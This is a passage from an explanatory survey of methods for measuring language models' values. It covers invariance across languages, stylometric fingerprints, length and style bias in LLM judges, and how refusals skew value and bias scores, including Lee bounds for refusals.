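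The size of the language effect probably also depends on the subject. *AIPsychoBench* reports that models scored higher in Arabic than in English on the God's love subscale of a self-worth questionnaire, by 20.2% of the maximum score. On a subscale about interest in religious activities, the increase was only 6.7%. It seems more likely that phrases about God's love have particularly strong associations in Arabic text than that Arabic makes models more religious generally, because we would expect a general effect to produce closer figures.

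Translation errors can't fully explain why models' answers change between languages, because a badly translated item should push all models in the same direction. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared three models on ten personal dilemmas in seven languages. Using the local language instead of English made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, and had no clear effect on GPT-5.4. Ten dilemmas are too few to be sure of this, but if it holds up, evaluators can't correct for language by subtracting the same amount from every model's score.

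### How much invariance to demand

Full invariance may be an unreasonable standard, since human tests often fail it too. *Personality traits across countries* describes broad support for the Big Five in many countries, but also a study of indigenous farmers in the Amazon that found only two of the five traits. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews a similar dispute about values. The political scientist Christian Welzel created an index of emancipative values, such as autonomy and equality, to compare countries. Sokolov found that only the part on pro-choice attitudes was invariant across countries. Welzel and several other survey researchers reply that useful comparisons don't require strict invariance. Meuleman and colleagues disagree, and show that violations can distort a study's conclusions.

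Welzel's side has some arithmetical support. Answers near the end of a rating scale have little room to vary, so loadings can shrink even if everyone understands the items the same way. Sühr and colleagues had to leave out 18 of the 60 items in their test because GPT-4 gave the same answer to each of them in all 100 runs. If a group of models all strongly endorsed honesty, their loadings on honesty items would probably be weak for this reason alone.

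Didenko and colleagues propose the weaker standard that a test should rank models in the same order when the circumstances change. Their benchmark has 224 scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action. A model's score is the proportion of its choices that favor emancipation over obedience, or secular over sacred values. They tested 20 models in English and 11 of those in Russian as well.

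Switching to Russian moved the scores by only about 0.03 to 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and mostly preserved the models' ranking. The rank correlation between the languages was 0.90 for emancipation and 0.79 for secular values. In the group's earlier study, which used short questions about attitudes, language often mattered more than the choice of model. Didenko and colleagues attribute the greater consistency mainly to the detailed scenarios. This is plausible, though the two studies also tested different values and models.

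The model's role had a much larger effect. Averaged over both types of value, the score was 0.57 when the model acted as an agent and 0.80 when it judged someone else's behavior. The rank correlation between roles averaged 0.65 for emancipation and 0.35 for secular values. Because each role has its own scenarios, Didenko and colleagues estimate that even a perfectly stable order of models would have given only 0.80 and 0.56. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role on both measures, while a Russian model, T-Lite, ranged from 4th to 19th on emancipation. They conclude that the order is dependable only at the extremes, and they reject invariance for the scores.

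This compromise seems reasonable for a claim such as "Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes more emancipative choices than most models." It wouldn't justify a claim about how many more, or about which of two models in the middle of the table ranks higher. A lenient standard is also easier to defend when a score predicts something outside the test. GYROval doesn't yet have an outside measure to predict, or human results for comparison.

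### What counts as a respondent

Tests of invariance in people typically use hundreds or thousands of mostly independent respondents. There are few models, and many are related. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many built on very few original ones. In GYROval, two of the 20 models, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, made identical choices on every scenario that both answered, so the panel effectively had 19 models.

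The survey statistician Leslie Kish's design effect gives a rough idea of the cost. If respondents come in clusters of n with a correlation of ρ within each cluster, the effective sample size for estimating an average is the number of respondents divided by

1 + ρ(n − 1)

Fifty models in ten families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within families, would give about as much information as 17 independent models (50/3). That is far too few to estimate the loadings of a 60-item test with any precision, let alone compare them between developers.

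Researchers also disagree about what counts as a respondent. Serapio-García and colleagues counted each combination of a persona and an instruction, Sühr and colleagues counted runs of one model, and Meyer and colleagues counted models. Variation between personas shows how a model portrays people, variation between runs mostly shows its randomness, and only variation between models bears directly on whether one model is more cautious than another. Repeating a test 30 times, as in the Royal Society Open Science study, gives a more precise average for each model, but the sample is still only five models.

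The choice of unit of analysis can decide whether a difference is statistically significant. Didenko and colleagues made 22 comparisons between English and Russian, one for each of 11 models on each of two types of value. When they treated each answer as independent, 11 of the differences were significant after correction for multiple tests, but none were when they treated each scenario as one observation. The scenario is the better unit here because the models usually gave the same answer every time they saw a scenario, so the repeats added almost no information.

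Researchers can run controlled comparisons on models that are hard to run on people. A survey of Russians and Americans compares different individuals, but a researcher can give one model the same item in both languages, or change a single word and ask again. Researchers could also train a model to be more cautious in situations unlike the test, then check whether scores on all ten items of a caution scale rise as their loadings predict. Repeating this with models from several developers would give direct evidence on whether the loadings are equal across models, which surveys of people can rarely provide for human groups.

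### Invariance without validity

An invariant test can still measure the wrong thing. Suppose an LLM judge gives longer answers higher scores for caution, by the same amount for every developer and language. The loadings, intercepts and noise would be equal across groups, and the scale would pass at every level, but θ would be length instead of caution. Invariance shows that a test measures the same thing in each group, and researchers need other evidence to show what it measures.

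GYROval may have a problem of this kind. In 141 items, Didenko and colleagues could tell from the wording which option expressed the emancipative or secular value, and that option came second in 129 of them. The second option was also slightly longer on average and contained nearly twice as many hedging words. In the main study, the options always appeared in the same order. A model with a mild preference for second options, or for hedged ones, would therefore score higher on most themes, in most roles and in both languages, and its rank would look stable.

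A pilot study found that the order of the answer options had no substantial effect, but its records don't give the sample size or the size of any effect. Didenko and colleagues plan to retest some of the models with the options in both orders. If the ranking holds, the order of the options can't explain it, but a preference for longer or more hedged answers still could.

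## Is the profile only writing style and length?

Length and hedging are a larger problem for profiles drawn from conversation than for GYROval's fixed options, because in conversation the model writes the whole answer and the evaluator infers its values from the prose. In Anthropic's study, for example, a habit of writing longer answers could by itself explain why Opus 4.7 leaned toward both caution and depth.

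### Identifying an author

Stylometry is the statistical identification of authors from features of their writing, and *POSNoise* (2020) dates it to the 19th century. A stylometrist collects texts by known authors, counts certain features in each text, and trains a classifier to predict the author of a new text from its counts. Function words such as "the" and "of" are especially useful because everyone needs them, whatever the subject, but uses them at slightly different rates.

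*Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to language models by counting short runs of words, characters and parts of speech. Parts of speech capture grammar without vocabulary, so "The plan is risky" and "The soup was cold" both become determiner, noun, verb, adjective. With these counts, a simple classifier separated texts by people, ChatGPT and Claude with an average F1 score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Models from the same family often had similar part-of-speech frequencies, and fine-tuning a model for chat changed them. Training therefore changes a model's style in addition to instilling any values.

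Stylometry has long had trouble separating style from topic. If one person writes mostly about films and another about football, a classifier can tell them apart by words like "director" and "goal" without learning anything about style. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, reduced the problem by training on texts from the same conversation, which gave a measure of style less dependent on content. Discarding certain kinds of words is a cruder remedy. The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) describes a model that used only nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and still recognized authors almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing) on samples that controlled for topic. The control may have let some topic information through, but these words also carry style, as in the choice between "big" and "substantial". *One-shot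 Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) calls it an open question whether style and content can be separated at all.

Stylometrists and people who evaluate models' values both worry about confusing style with content. Giving every model the same prompts helps only if the prompts fix the subject, because models otherwise tend to choose different ones. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 open-weight models openings such as "Actually," without the usual chat formatting and let them continue. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%. DeepSeek's models wrote about religion 4.6% of the time, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS.

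These are differences in content, but it would be odd to conclude that DeepSeek's models value religion. The differences don't measure ability either. GPT-OSS almost never wrote about law, yet Kwon and Zou note that it isn't necessarily worse than the others on legal benchmarks. The most likely source of these differences is the mix of texts in each model's training data. Evidence that a fingerprint captures more than style is therefore not enough to show that it captures values.

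### What a classifier picks up

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a neural network to tell apart GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. All five models answered the same prompts, and the network learned from 10,000 answers per model. It identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Sun and colleagues then made several altered versions of the answers and trained a new network on each.

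| Version of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and other special characters removed | 95.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Only the layout kept (headings, lists, bold text) | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Sun and colleagues find the signal in both wording and content. The shuffled answers have lost their grammar and argument, so the classifier must rely on which words appear and how often. For example, ChatGPT favored "certainly" and "overall," while Claude favored "according to" and "based on." Accuracy also stayed above 90% after paraphrasing and translation, so Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning matters more than exact word choice.

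Neither kind of alteration separates wording from content, so that conclusion is too strong. If someone shuffles the words of an answer about the restaurant plan, "lease," "savings" and "failure" still show which risks it covered. A paraphrase or translation usually keeps the number of points, their order and the amount of detail, all of which can be habits of style. The summaries remove more of these habits, and accuracy falls to 58.1%. The remaining differences might include what each model prioritizes, which an evaluator of values would want to measure.

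Sun and colleagues also asked a language model to describe the differences. It called ChatGPT's answers detailed and in-depth, and Claude's concise and direct. Those descriptions would put the two models at opposite ends of an axis from Depth to Brevity, although the experiment wasn't designed to measure values.

A classifier can identify models with 97% accuracy by adding up many small differences, so high accuracy doesn't show that the models differ greatly in any one respect, and every difference could be trivial. Suppose a word appears in 50% of one model's answers and 55% of another's. That word alone is almost useless for identification. But with 400 such words, each varying independently, the best classifier would be right about 84% of the time, and with 1,000 it would be right about 94% of the time. Real words don't vary independently, so a classifier would need more of them to reach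 the same accuracy.

### Removing style step by step

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (October 2026), Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues removed surface cues more systematically. They compared models from eight families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, on 799 open-ended prompts. They first cut words from the beginning and end of each answer, where stock phrases are common. Next they removed formatting, then capitals, punctuation and emojis. Separately, they had a language model paraphrase the answers, then applied all the cuts to the paraphrases.

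One classifier was trained on length, layout, punctuation and repetition. Another used the frequencies of words and strings of characters. A third used an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text's meaning. The last column shows results for a classifier that combines all three with measures of vocabulary and grammar. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

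| Version of the answers | Length and layout | Words and characters | Embedding | All evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4% | 80.1% | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| Beginning and end cut | 48.8% | 76.3% | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Formatting also removed | 41.9% | 72.5% | 56.2% | 71.9% |
| Capitals, punctuation and emojis also removed | 25.6% | 67.8% | 50.9% | 67.0% |
| Fully paraphrased | 48.1% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 71.9% |
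| Paraphrased, then all of the cuts | 23.1% | 53.9% | 41.9% | 55.9% |

The embedding column is the most informative for the dispute about values. Removing openings, layout and punctuation should barely change what an answer means, yet accuracy fell from 66.0% to 50.9%. Modarres and colleagues conclude that embeddings capture some style along with meaning. An evaluator who uses embeddings to compare the content of models' answers will therefore partly be comparing their writing style.

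The final 55.9% is more than four times the rate for guessing, so a lot of identifying information remains even after the harshest treatment. Some of it may not be content, since paraphrases can preserve length and the order of points. But these results are evidence against the simplest style explanation, that models differ only in formatting and favorite phrases.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. When Modarres and colleagues trained on the other prompts and tested on five kinds of task, they identified the model for 95.3% of arguments and pieces of advice, 87.8% of creative texts and 84.7% of explanations, but only 35.9% of rewrites of a given text and 39.4% of texts combining given sources. This pattern fits the realist view, since we would expect values to matter most in advice. But length, tone and structure can also vary freely in advice, while a rewriting task restricts all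 three. The study used 40 prompts per task and didn't measure values, so we can't tell from it whether values or this stylistic freedom explains the pattern.

### Why identifying a model does not reveal its values

Most commercial models differ in training data, size, fine-tuning and intended character, so any of these could explain why we can tell them apart. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) eliminated most of these differences by training small models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) of educational web text, with no later training to make them helpful or give them a particular character. They tried to identify which of three models had written a text, a task where guessing would succeed 33.3% of the time.

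| What differed between the three models | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Size (0.5, 1 or 3 billion parameters) | 55.6% |
| Learning rate (how much each training step changes the model) | 49.4% |
| Random seed (starting weights and order of the data) | 46.1% |
| Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 43.0% |
| Starting weights only | 39.9% |

Except in the comparison of sizes, the models had identical architectures and nearly identical scores on standard tests of ability. An incidental difference in training, such as a different random seed, is therefore enough to give a model a detectable fingerprint, even when nobody intended the models to differ in character.

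The study shows that telling two models apart is weak evidence that their values differ. It doesn't show that these models had the same values, because Suzuki and colleagues did not measure values, and a random seed could in principle affect values too. Suppose we are 50% confident that two models differ in their values. If a classifier would tell them apart 99% of the time when their values differ and 95% of the time when they don't, its success should raise our confidence only to 51%, since 0.99/(0.99 + 0.95) = 0.51. The 95% is an assumption, but fingerprints have so many harmless sources that the true figure for commercial models is probably high.

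Modarres and colleagues found something similar with fine-tuning. They trained small add-ons to two models on mathematics problems, then varied how strongly the add-ons affected the output. The stronger the effect, the easier it was to distinguish the adapted model from the original. This result alone doesn't show that the mathematics training changed either model's values.

These accuracies are far below 97%, and random seeds can't plausibly explain most of the difference between Claude and ChatGPT. But deliberate training can alter style too. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, their accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The models could have learned ChatGPT's phrasing, its priorities, or both from those conversations.

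### How length gets into a value score

Even a perfect judge can score a wordy model higher on a value. Many evaluators mark a value as present if it appears anywhere in an answer, and a longer answer has more places for it to appear. Suppose each paragraph has a 10% chance of containing a warning. A two-paragraph answer will then contain at least one warning 19% of the time, and a six-paragraph answer 47% of the time. The judge correctly reports that the longer answers contain warnings more often, but the evaluator would be wrong to conclude from this that the wordy model cares more about risk.

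Anthropic's labeler marked each of the 339 values as present or absent. A long answer has more places to express both caution and deference, so the method doesn't automatically favor Caution over Deference. It would still distort the comparison if extra paragraphs contain caveats more often than compliments.

Real LLM judges also have biases. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted in markdown and one in plain prose, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. Bias was the proportion of pairs in which a judge preferred markdown minus the proportion in which it preferred plain prose, and it ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

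Length had less consistent effects. When one answer was a padded version of the other, Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) preferred the longer one, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12). Switching judges could therefore reverse the direction of the bias.

Yet *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges, including these three. On a standard set of chatbot answers, the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. The two studies probably disagree because Soumik added length without adding content, whereas Norman and colleagues used a single set of instructions and ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in quality as well as length. Neither result shows that length won't affect a judge's scores for caution or warmth, so evaluators need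 to check this with their own instructions.

Tone can matter as much as length. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues rewrote 600 research ideas from published papers to sound grander, more confident or more novel, among other changes. They also weakened some versions by removing supporting detail or adding logical flaws. The judging programs scored a strong idea in plain language above a weak idea in persuasive language in only 55.4% of cases. This rose to 89.9% when another program told the judge which stylistic features to discount.

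Ji and colleagues warn that a judge can have no style bias and still be useless, as when it gives every idea 7 out of 10. Evaluators should therefore check both that a judge's caution score stays the same when only the wording changes and that it falls when someone deletes the warning from the text.

### When style and values conflict

The studies of judges above concern the quality of answers. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested values directly by varying them separately from style. It focused on reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models to produce the higher-scoring ones. It tested two dedicated reward models and four general models acting as judges.

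The researchers built profiles of imaginary users from real answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in over 100 countries about subjects such as religion, family and immigration. Each profile also specified whether the user preferred answers that were long or short, easy or difficult to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold. GPT-4o then wrote two answers to each real question, such as whether family is important, taking a different stance in each. It rewrote both answers in every combination of these styles.

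The crucial test compared an answer that matched the user's values but had the wrong style with one that had the right style but fit the user's values less well. The instructions didn't specify which should count for more. All six models favored style, by an average of 32.8 percentage points, so they chose the answer with the right style about two times in three. The profiles contained around 200 statements about values and only four about style, so the models might have had trouble finding the relevant values. But the preference for style remained when Ghate and colleagues included only four value statements, at least one of them relevant.

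The best models chose correctly more than 99% of the time when given only the relevant facts about the user, but their accuracy was at most about 75% with the full profile, even when the instructions specified which preference took priority. The models can recognize a value in an answer, but they rely on it less when an easier cue favors a different answer.

The size of the effect may be specific to this experiment. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that the answer labeled as a worse match was sometimes only more neutral, for example on abortion, whereas the difference between a warm and a cold answer was probably obvious. A stronger conflict of values might have shifted more choices. The models also had to predict a user's preference, which is a different task from scoring how cautious an answer is.

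The result still matters for value profiles because judges that follow style when it conflicts with values may do the same when they label another model's answers. Also, if developers use such reward models to instill a value, they may instill the style that usually accompanies it. Without any information about the user, most of the models in *EVALUESTEER* preferred long answers, though Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred short ones. The models also tended to prefer cold answers and secular views. Training on those preferences could produce a model that combines secular views with a cold, wordy style, even though neither implies the other.

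### Controls and their limits

A forced choice removes the model's own prose from the measurement, because the evaluator records whether the model picks "invest" or "wait" rather than scoring an essay about the restaurant. But the options have a style too. Some options in GYROval are longer and more hedged than others, and *EVALUESTEER* suggests that models respond to such differences. The evaluator should therefore write a long and a short version of each option and test each option's long version against the other's short version. If a model chooses the cautious option 80% of the time when it is longer and 40% when it is shorter, its average preference for caution is 60%, and length moves its choice by 20 points in either direction. A study that tested only the first pairing would report 80%.

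Rewriting every answer in the same style and length keeps the richer information in free text, but the rewriter may leave some of the original style in place, as the paraphrases in the study by Modarres and colleagues probably did. It can also change the content too much. A model that must compress five paragraphs into one may drop the warning about leases, so the result partly reflects the rewriter's priorities.

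*RATE* (2024) addresses a related problem: a rewriter told to change only one thing changes others too. If an evaluator compares an original answer with a shortened version, the difference in score includes these side effects. *RATE* instead lengthens the shortened version again and compares the two rewrites. Both contain the rewriter's habits, which should largely cancel. This changed the estimated effects of length, sentiment and complexity on reward model scores, so the side effects were large enough to matter. However, a second rewrite can't restore a warning that the first one deleted.

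Asking the original model for a short, plain answer is often better, because that model then selects what to keep. The answer still carries a fingerprint, though. When Sun and colleagues limited four open-weight models to one paragraph of at most 100 words, their accuracy at identifying the model fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. That is acceptable when evaluating values, since the aim is to make length equal, and the models may still differ in other ways.

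Statistical adjustment is the cheapest control, because it works on answers that researchers have already collected. Suppose a study compares two groups of models and finds that the caution score of an answer correlates at 0.50 with the group it came from. Length correlates at 0.70 with the score and 0.60 with the group. The partial correlation estimates how strongly the score and the group would correlate if length were constant:

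r = (0.50 − 0.70 × 0.60) / √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.60²)) = 0.08 / 0.57 = 0.14

Before the adjustment for length, the group accounted for 25% of the variance in the caution score (0.50²). After it, the group accounted for about 2% of the variance that length left unexplained (0.14²). Nearly all of the apparent difference in caution therefore overlapped with a difference in length.

Small errors in the inputs can change the partial correlation substantially. If the correlations with length were 0.60 and 0.50, it would be 0.29, and if they were 0.75 and 0.65, it would be 0.02. The formula also assumes straight-line relationships and adjusts only for what the researcher measured, so using word count does not adjust for tone or layout. If a model writes long answers because it is cautious, adjusting for length also removes some of the caution that the study was meant to measure.

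### Brevity and warmth as values

Some critics of style controls would say this last problem is general, because people and models often express values through style. A doctor who gives bad news gently is being kind, largely through her tone. Likewise, a model might write at length to help the user understand the reasons and decide for herself. Anthropic's Depth versus Brevity axis gives this argument some support. User empowerment is among the strongest contributors to Depth, and respect for preferences is among the strongest contributors to Brevity. Both sound like more than measures of length.

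The labels can't show whether the profile is only style and length, because a labeler might see user empowerment in any sufficiently thorough explanation. The answer also depends on how broadly "value" is defined. Huang and colleagues count professionalism as a value, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes normative patterns in Claude's answers without attributing values to Claude as an agent. In that broad sense, brevity is plainly a value. If a value must be a disposition that holds across situations and wordings, brevity qualifies only if the model also favors it outside its own writing.

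Of the three traits, candor is the strongest candidate for a value, because admitting an error changes what an answer tells the user, and rewording can't make up for omitting the admission. Warmth mixes style with values, since it covers jokes and friendly phrases as well as attention to how the user will cope. Brevity is the most doubtful candidate. A model that respects the user's time should write less when she is in a hurry and more when she asks for a full account of her tax options. If it writes 80 words in both cases, its brevity is better explained by habit.

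### Leaving no room for style

An evaluator can test for a value by checking whether the preference persists when the answer leaves no room for style. In the restaurant case, the evaluator could ask each model for a single number, the percentage of her savings that the user should invest. If the model that wrote five paragraphs of warnings answers 30 and the more cheerful model answers 80, length and tone can't explain the difference. If both answer 40, the warnings probably reflected the first model's writing style more than its values. The evaluator should also ask what percentage she should keep, to catch a model that tends to give low numbers whatever the question.

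Similar tests could work for the other traits. For candor, the evaluator could give the model a figure it cannot check, then have it complete a report form with a yes/no box for "all figures checked." For warmth, the evaluator could limit the reply to twenty words, so that the model has to choose between a word of comfort and one more fact. For brevity, the model could choose between a one-page and a ten-page briefing for a manager, with the manager's needs varying from case to case. This test uses the length of someone else's text because a one-number answer from the model is always brief.

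Such tests will miss values that exist only in how a model communicates. A model could be consistently gentle with upset users and still allocate money or fill in forms exactly as a blunt one does. Short answers are also prone to the same response biases as questionnaires, and a model may act differently when it has no space to reason. A negative result is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one.

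In Haonan Huang's study of moral dilemmas, the models' free answers agreed with their numerical ratings. Ratings have no writing style, so this agreement is evidence that the answers reflect more than style. Anthropic's axes are measured only from conversational prose, so the finding that Opus 4.7 is cautious does not yet have the same support.

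## Do refusals distort the profile?

Even a test that leaves no room for style depends on the model answering. A model asked what percentage of her savings the user should put into the restaurant may reply that it can't give financial advice. The evaluator must then decide whether to leave the refusal out as missing data, score it at the midpoint of the scale as if it were neutral, or treat it as a meaningful response, for instance by counting it as the most cautious answer possible.

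Suppose two models get the same 100 prompts, and each answer earns a caution score from 0 to 1. Model A answers 95 prompts and averages 0.60, while Model B answers 60 and averages 0.70.

| How the evaluator codes a refusal | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Midpoint (0.5) | 0.595 | 0.62 |
| Fully cautious (1) | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Not cautious at all (0) | 0.57 | 0.42 |

Depending on how evaluators code refusals, model B looks much more cautious than model A, barely more cautious, or less cautious. Few evaluators would deliberately choose the coding that makes B look less cautious, but a program that searches answers for warnings would apply it automatically, because "I can't help with that" contains no warning.

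In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) found a similar error in tests for social bias. They gave three small open-weight models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused any, and in one set of prompts it refused 43 of 60 about North Koreans but 20 of 60 about Americans. Many studies discard refusals before scoring, which hides this gap. When Kashif and colleagues kept them, a word-list program scored nearly all of them as unbiased, and the ratio of bias scores for North Koreans to those for Americans fell from 2.16 to 1.95. The additional refusals therefore made the treatment of North Koreans appear better.

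Finding the refusals was also error-prone. In a second set of prompts, a search missed 20 refusals containing "I can't" because it didn't match curly apostrophes. This lowered the measured ratio of refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15.

### Refusals as missing data

Leaving refusals out is harmless only under certain conditions. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), a study of language models' survey answers, explains two of them. Answers are "missing completely at random" if the gaps have no systematic cause, such as when a server fails on a few prompts, and the remaining answers then give an unbiased average. Answers are "missing at random" if the gaps depend on something the evaluator has recorded and can adjust for, such as when a model refuses half of all medical questions regardless of what it would have answered.

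Gaps in the data distort the profile when they depend on the missing answers themselves. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) describes this pattern, called "missing not at random," as typical. A model that declines whenever it would otherwise have recommended a risk will look more cautious than it is. The evaluator can't rule this out without seeing the withheld answers.

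Models' refusals tend to follow a pattern. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer one survey only when the prompt gave it a partisan motive, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 often failed to answer when the prompt gave no motive. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a study of values in Europe, excluded any question that at least one model refused completely. One excluded question asked where the respondent stands between left and right, and another asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. People declined to answer these two questions more often than any others, so the exclusions probably removed some of the most contentious material.

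The evaluator can still calculate how much the refusals could matter. If a model answers a share q of the prompts with an average score of y, its average over all the prompts must lie between

q·y and q·y + (1 − q)

The lower limit is the average if every withheld answer had scored 0, and the upper limit is the average if every one had scored 1. Model A's full average is therefore between 0.57 and 0.62, and model B's is between 0.42 and 0.82. These ranges overlap, so the apparent order of the two models may be wrong. B is certain to be more cautious than A only if its withheld answers would have averaged more than 0.50, and certain to be less cautious only if they would have averaged less than 0.375. Repeating the 60 answered prompts would not narrow B's range, because its width equals the refusal rate.

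Such worst-case bounds can cast doubt on a result that holds up under other checks. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) estimated how much models' survey answers change with a stated political ideology. Comparing only matching questions and profiles gave similar results. But for Claude Haiku 5.5 the worst-case range ran from −0.045 to 1.146, so even the direction of the effect was not guaranteed.

A and B got the same prompts, so the evaluator could also compare them on only the prompts both answered. That comparison is fair, but those prompts may be the least contentious.

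### Narrower bounds

In 2009 the economist David Lee proposed narrower bounds for studies of job training, where researchers know wages only for people who have jobs. An evaluator can use Lee bounds to compare a language model's answers to two kinds of user when the model answers one kind more often. The bounds assume that switching a user from one kind to the other can only add answers, or can only remove them.

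Suppose a model answers 8 of 10 liberal users, with scores of 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. It answers 4 of 10 conservative users, with an average score of 4. Under Lee's assumption, any user who would get an answer as a conservative would also get one as a liberal. Half of the eight liberal answers therefore went to users the model would have refused if they were conservative.

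The evaluator doesn't know which half, so she calculates both extremes. Dropping the four highest scores leaves an average of 5.5, and dropping the four lowest leaves 7.5. Among users who would get an answer either way, being liberal raises the score by 1.5 to 3.5 points. The worst-case range for all users would be −2.4 to 5.6. Lee bounds are narrower because they add an assumption and describe only the users who would always get an answer.

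### Engagement and stance

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, September 2026) is the most thorough application of these ideas to language models. It separates whether a system takes a position (engagement) from which position it takes (stance). It counts an answer that sets out both sides without endorsing either as a refusal.

Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems on abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza. In most of them, the user revealed a randomly assigned view through small talk. The user then asked a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a straight answer. Two LLM judges classified each answer and scored the stances from 0 to 10.

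On abortion, users ranged over five steps from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The slopes in the table show how many points a system's stance moved toward the user's side with each step. The bounds apply to the total difference between the strongly conservative and strongly liberal groups.

| System | Answers refused | Slope, refusals missing | Slope, refusals scored 5 | Lee bounds | Worst-case bounds |
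|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 3.53 to 3.66 | 1.47 to 4.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.43 to 4.57 | −7.95 to 8.13 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.73 | 0.15 | 3.32 to 4.61 | −7.67 to 8.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 | 0.36 | 7.77 to 8.39 | −6.26 to 9.51 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0.43 | 0.20 | 1.15 to 2.19 | −7.11 to 8.88 |

Google's Gemma 4 refused every time. Scoring refusals at 5 makes the systems that refuse most appear to barely change their stance from user to user, although DeepSeek's stance shifts by about eight points when it takes a position. This scoring also hides which users are given a position. Claude took one in 35% of its responses to strongly conservative users, but in at most 5% of its responses to any other group.

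On climate change, counting refusals as 5 has the opposite effect, raising Gemma's slope from 0.20 to 0.69. Gemma took a position in only about half of its answers to skeptics, but those positions were close to the scientific consensus, averaging 9.47 out of 10 for the strongest skeptics. Counting the other half as 5s lowers that average to about 7.2. Gemma's answers then appear to move toward the skeptics' view, although they either stayed close to the consensus or took no position.

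Scoring a refusal at the midpoint is defensible if the score describes only what a reader sees. When Timoneda hand-scored answers from a pilot study, he gave a 5 or a 6 to 550 of the 555 that the judges later excluded, nearly all as refusals. But a balanced text is weak evidence that the model is moderate. Reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the stance of the remaining answers avoids this problem, and Kashif and colleagues recommend the same for tests of bias.

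Lee's assumption may not hold here. Models generate text partly at random, so the same conversation might get an answer on one run and a refusal on the next. Timoneda supports the assumption with the overall difference in refusal rates between groups, but some individual conversations could still differ in the opposite direction. On abortion, only GPT-5.5's result holds under the worst-case bounds, which don't need this assumption.

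### Forcing an answer

Evaluators often try to prevent refusals by demanding an answer. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works on 16 open-weight models, most of them now old. The models had to answer as a person of a given race, gender, religion or disability status, judging whether a text was offensive or polite, or whether one sentence followed from another. Some prompts left the form of the answer open, others added "only answer with the label," and the strictest also told the model it had to pick an option.

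On the offensiveness task, Llama 3 8B refused 55% of the open prompts, Qwen1.5 32B 52% and Gemma 2 9B 40%. Judging from their overall averages, Llama refused only about 8% of the stricter prompts and the other two refused almost none. On average, telling models to pick an option did not reduce refusals any further than telling them to answer with only a label.

The study describes the older Llama 2 models as following the same trend, but its figures suggest the reverse. The 7B version refused 61% of the open prompts and 77% of all prompts, so it must have refused the stricter ones more often. Some of the apparent refusals may have been answers. The detection program counted any response that began with "No" as a refusal, and the two open wordings with the most refusals both asked whether a person "would" classify the text in a certain way, which "No" could answer.

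Overall, the prompt mattered less than the model, the task or the persona. The main drawback of forcing an answer is that it may not reflect what the model does when it isn't pressed. When Timoneda asked Mistral about Catalan independence, it took a position in 1% of its first answers, 13% after one demand for a direct answer and 61% after a second. A profile built from the last set of answers would describe Mistral under pressure, whereas most users would have seen it decline to take a position.

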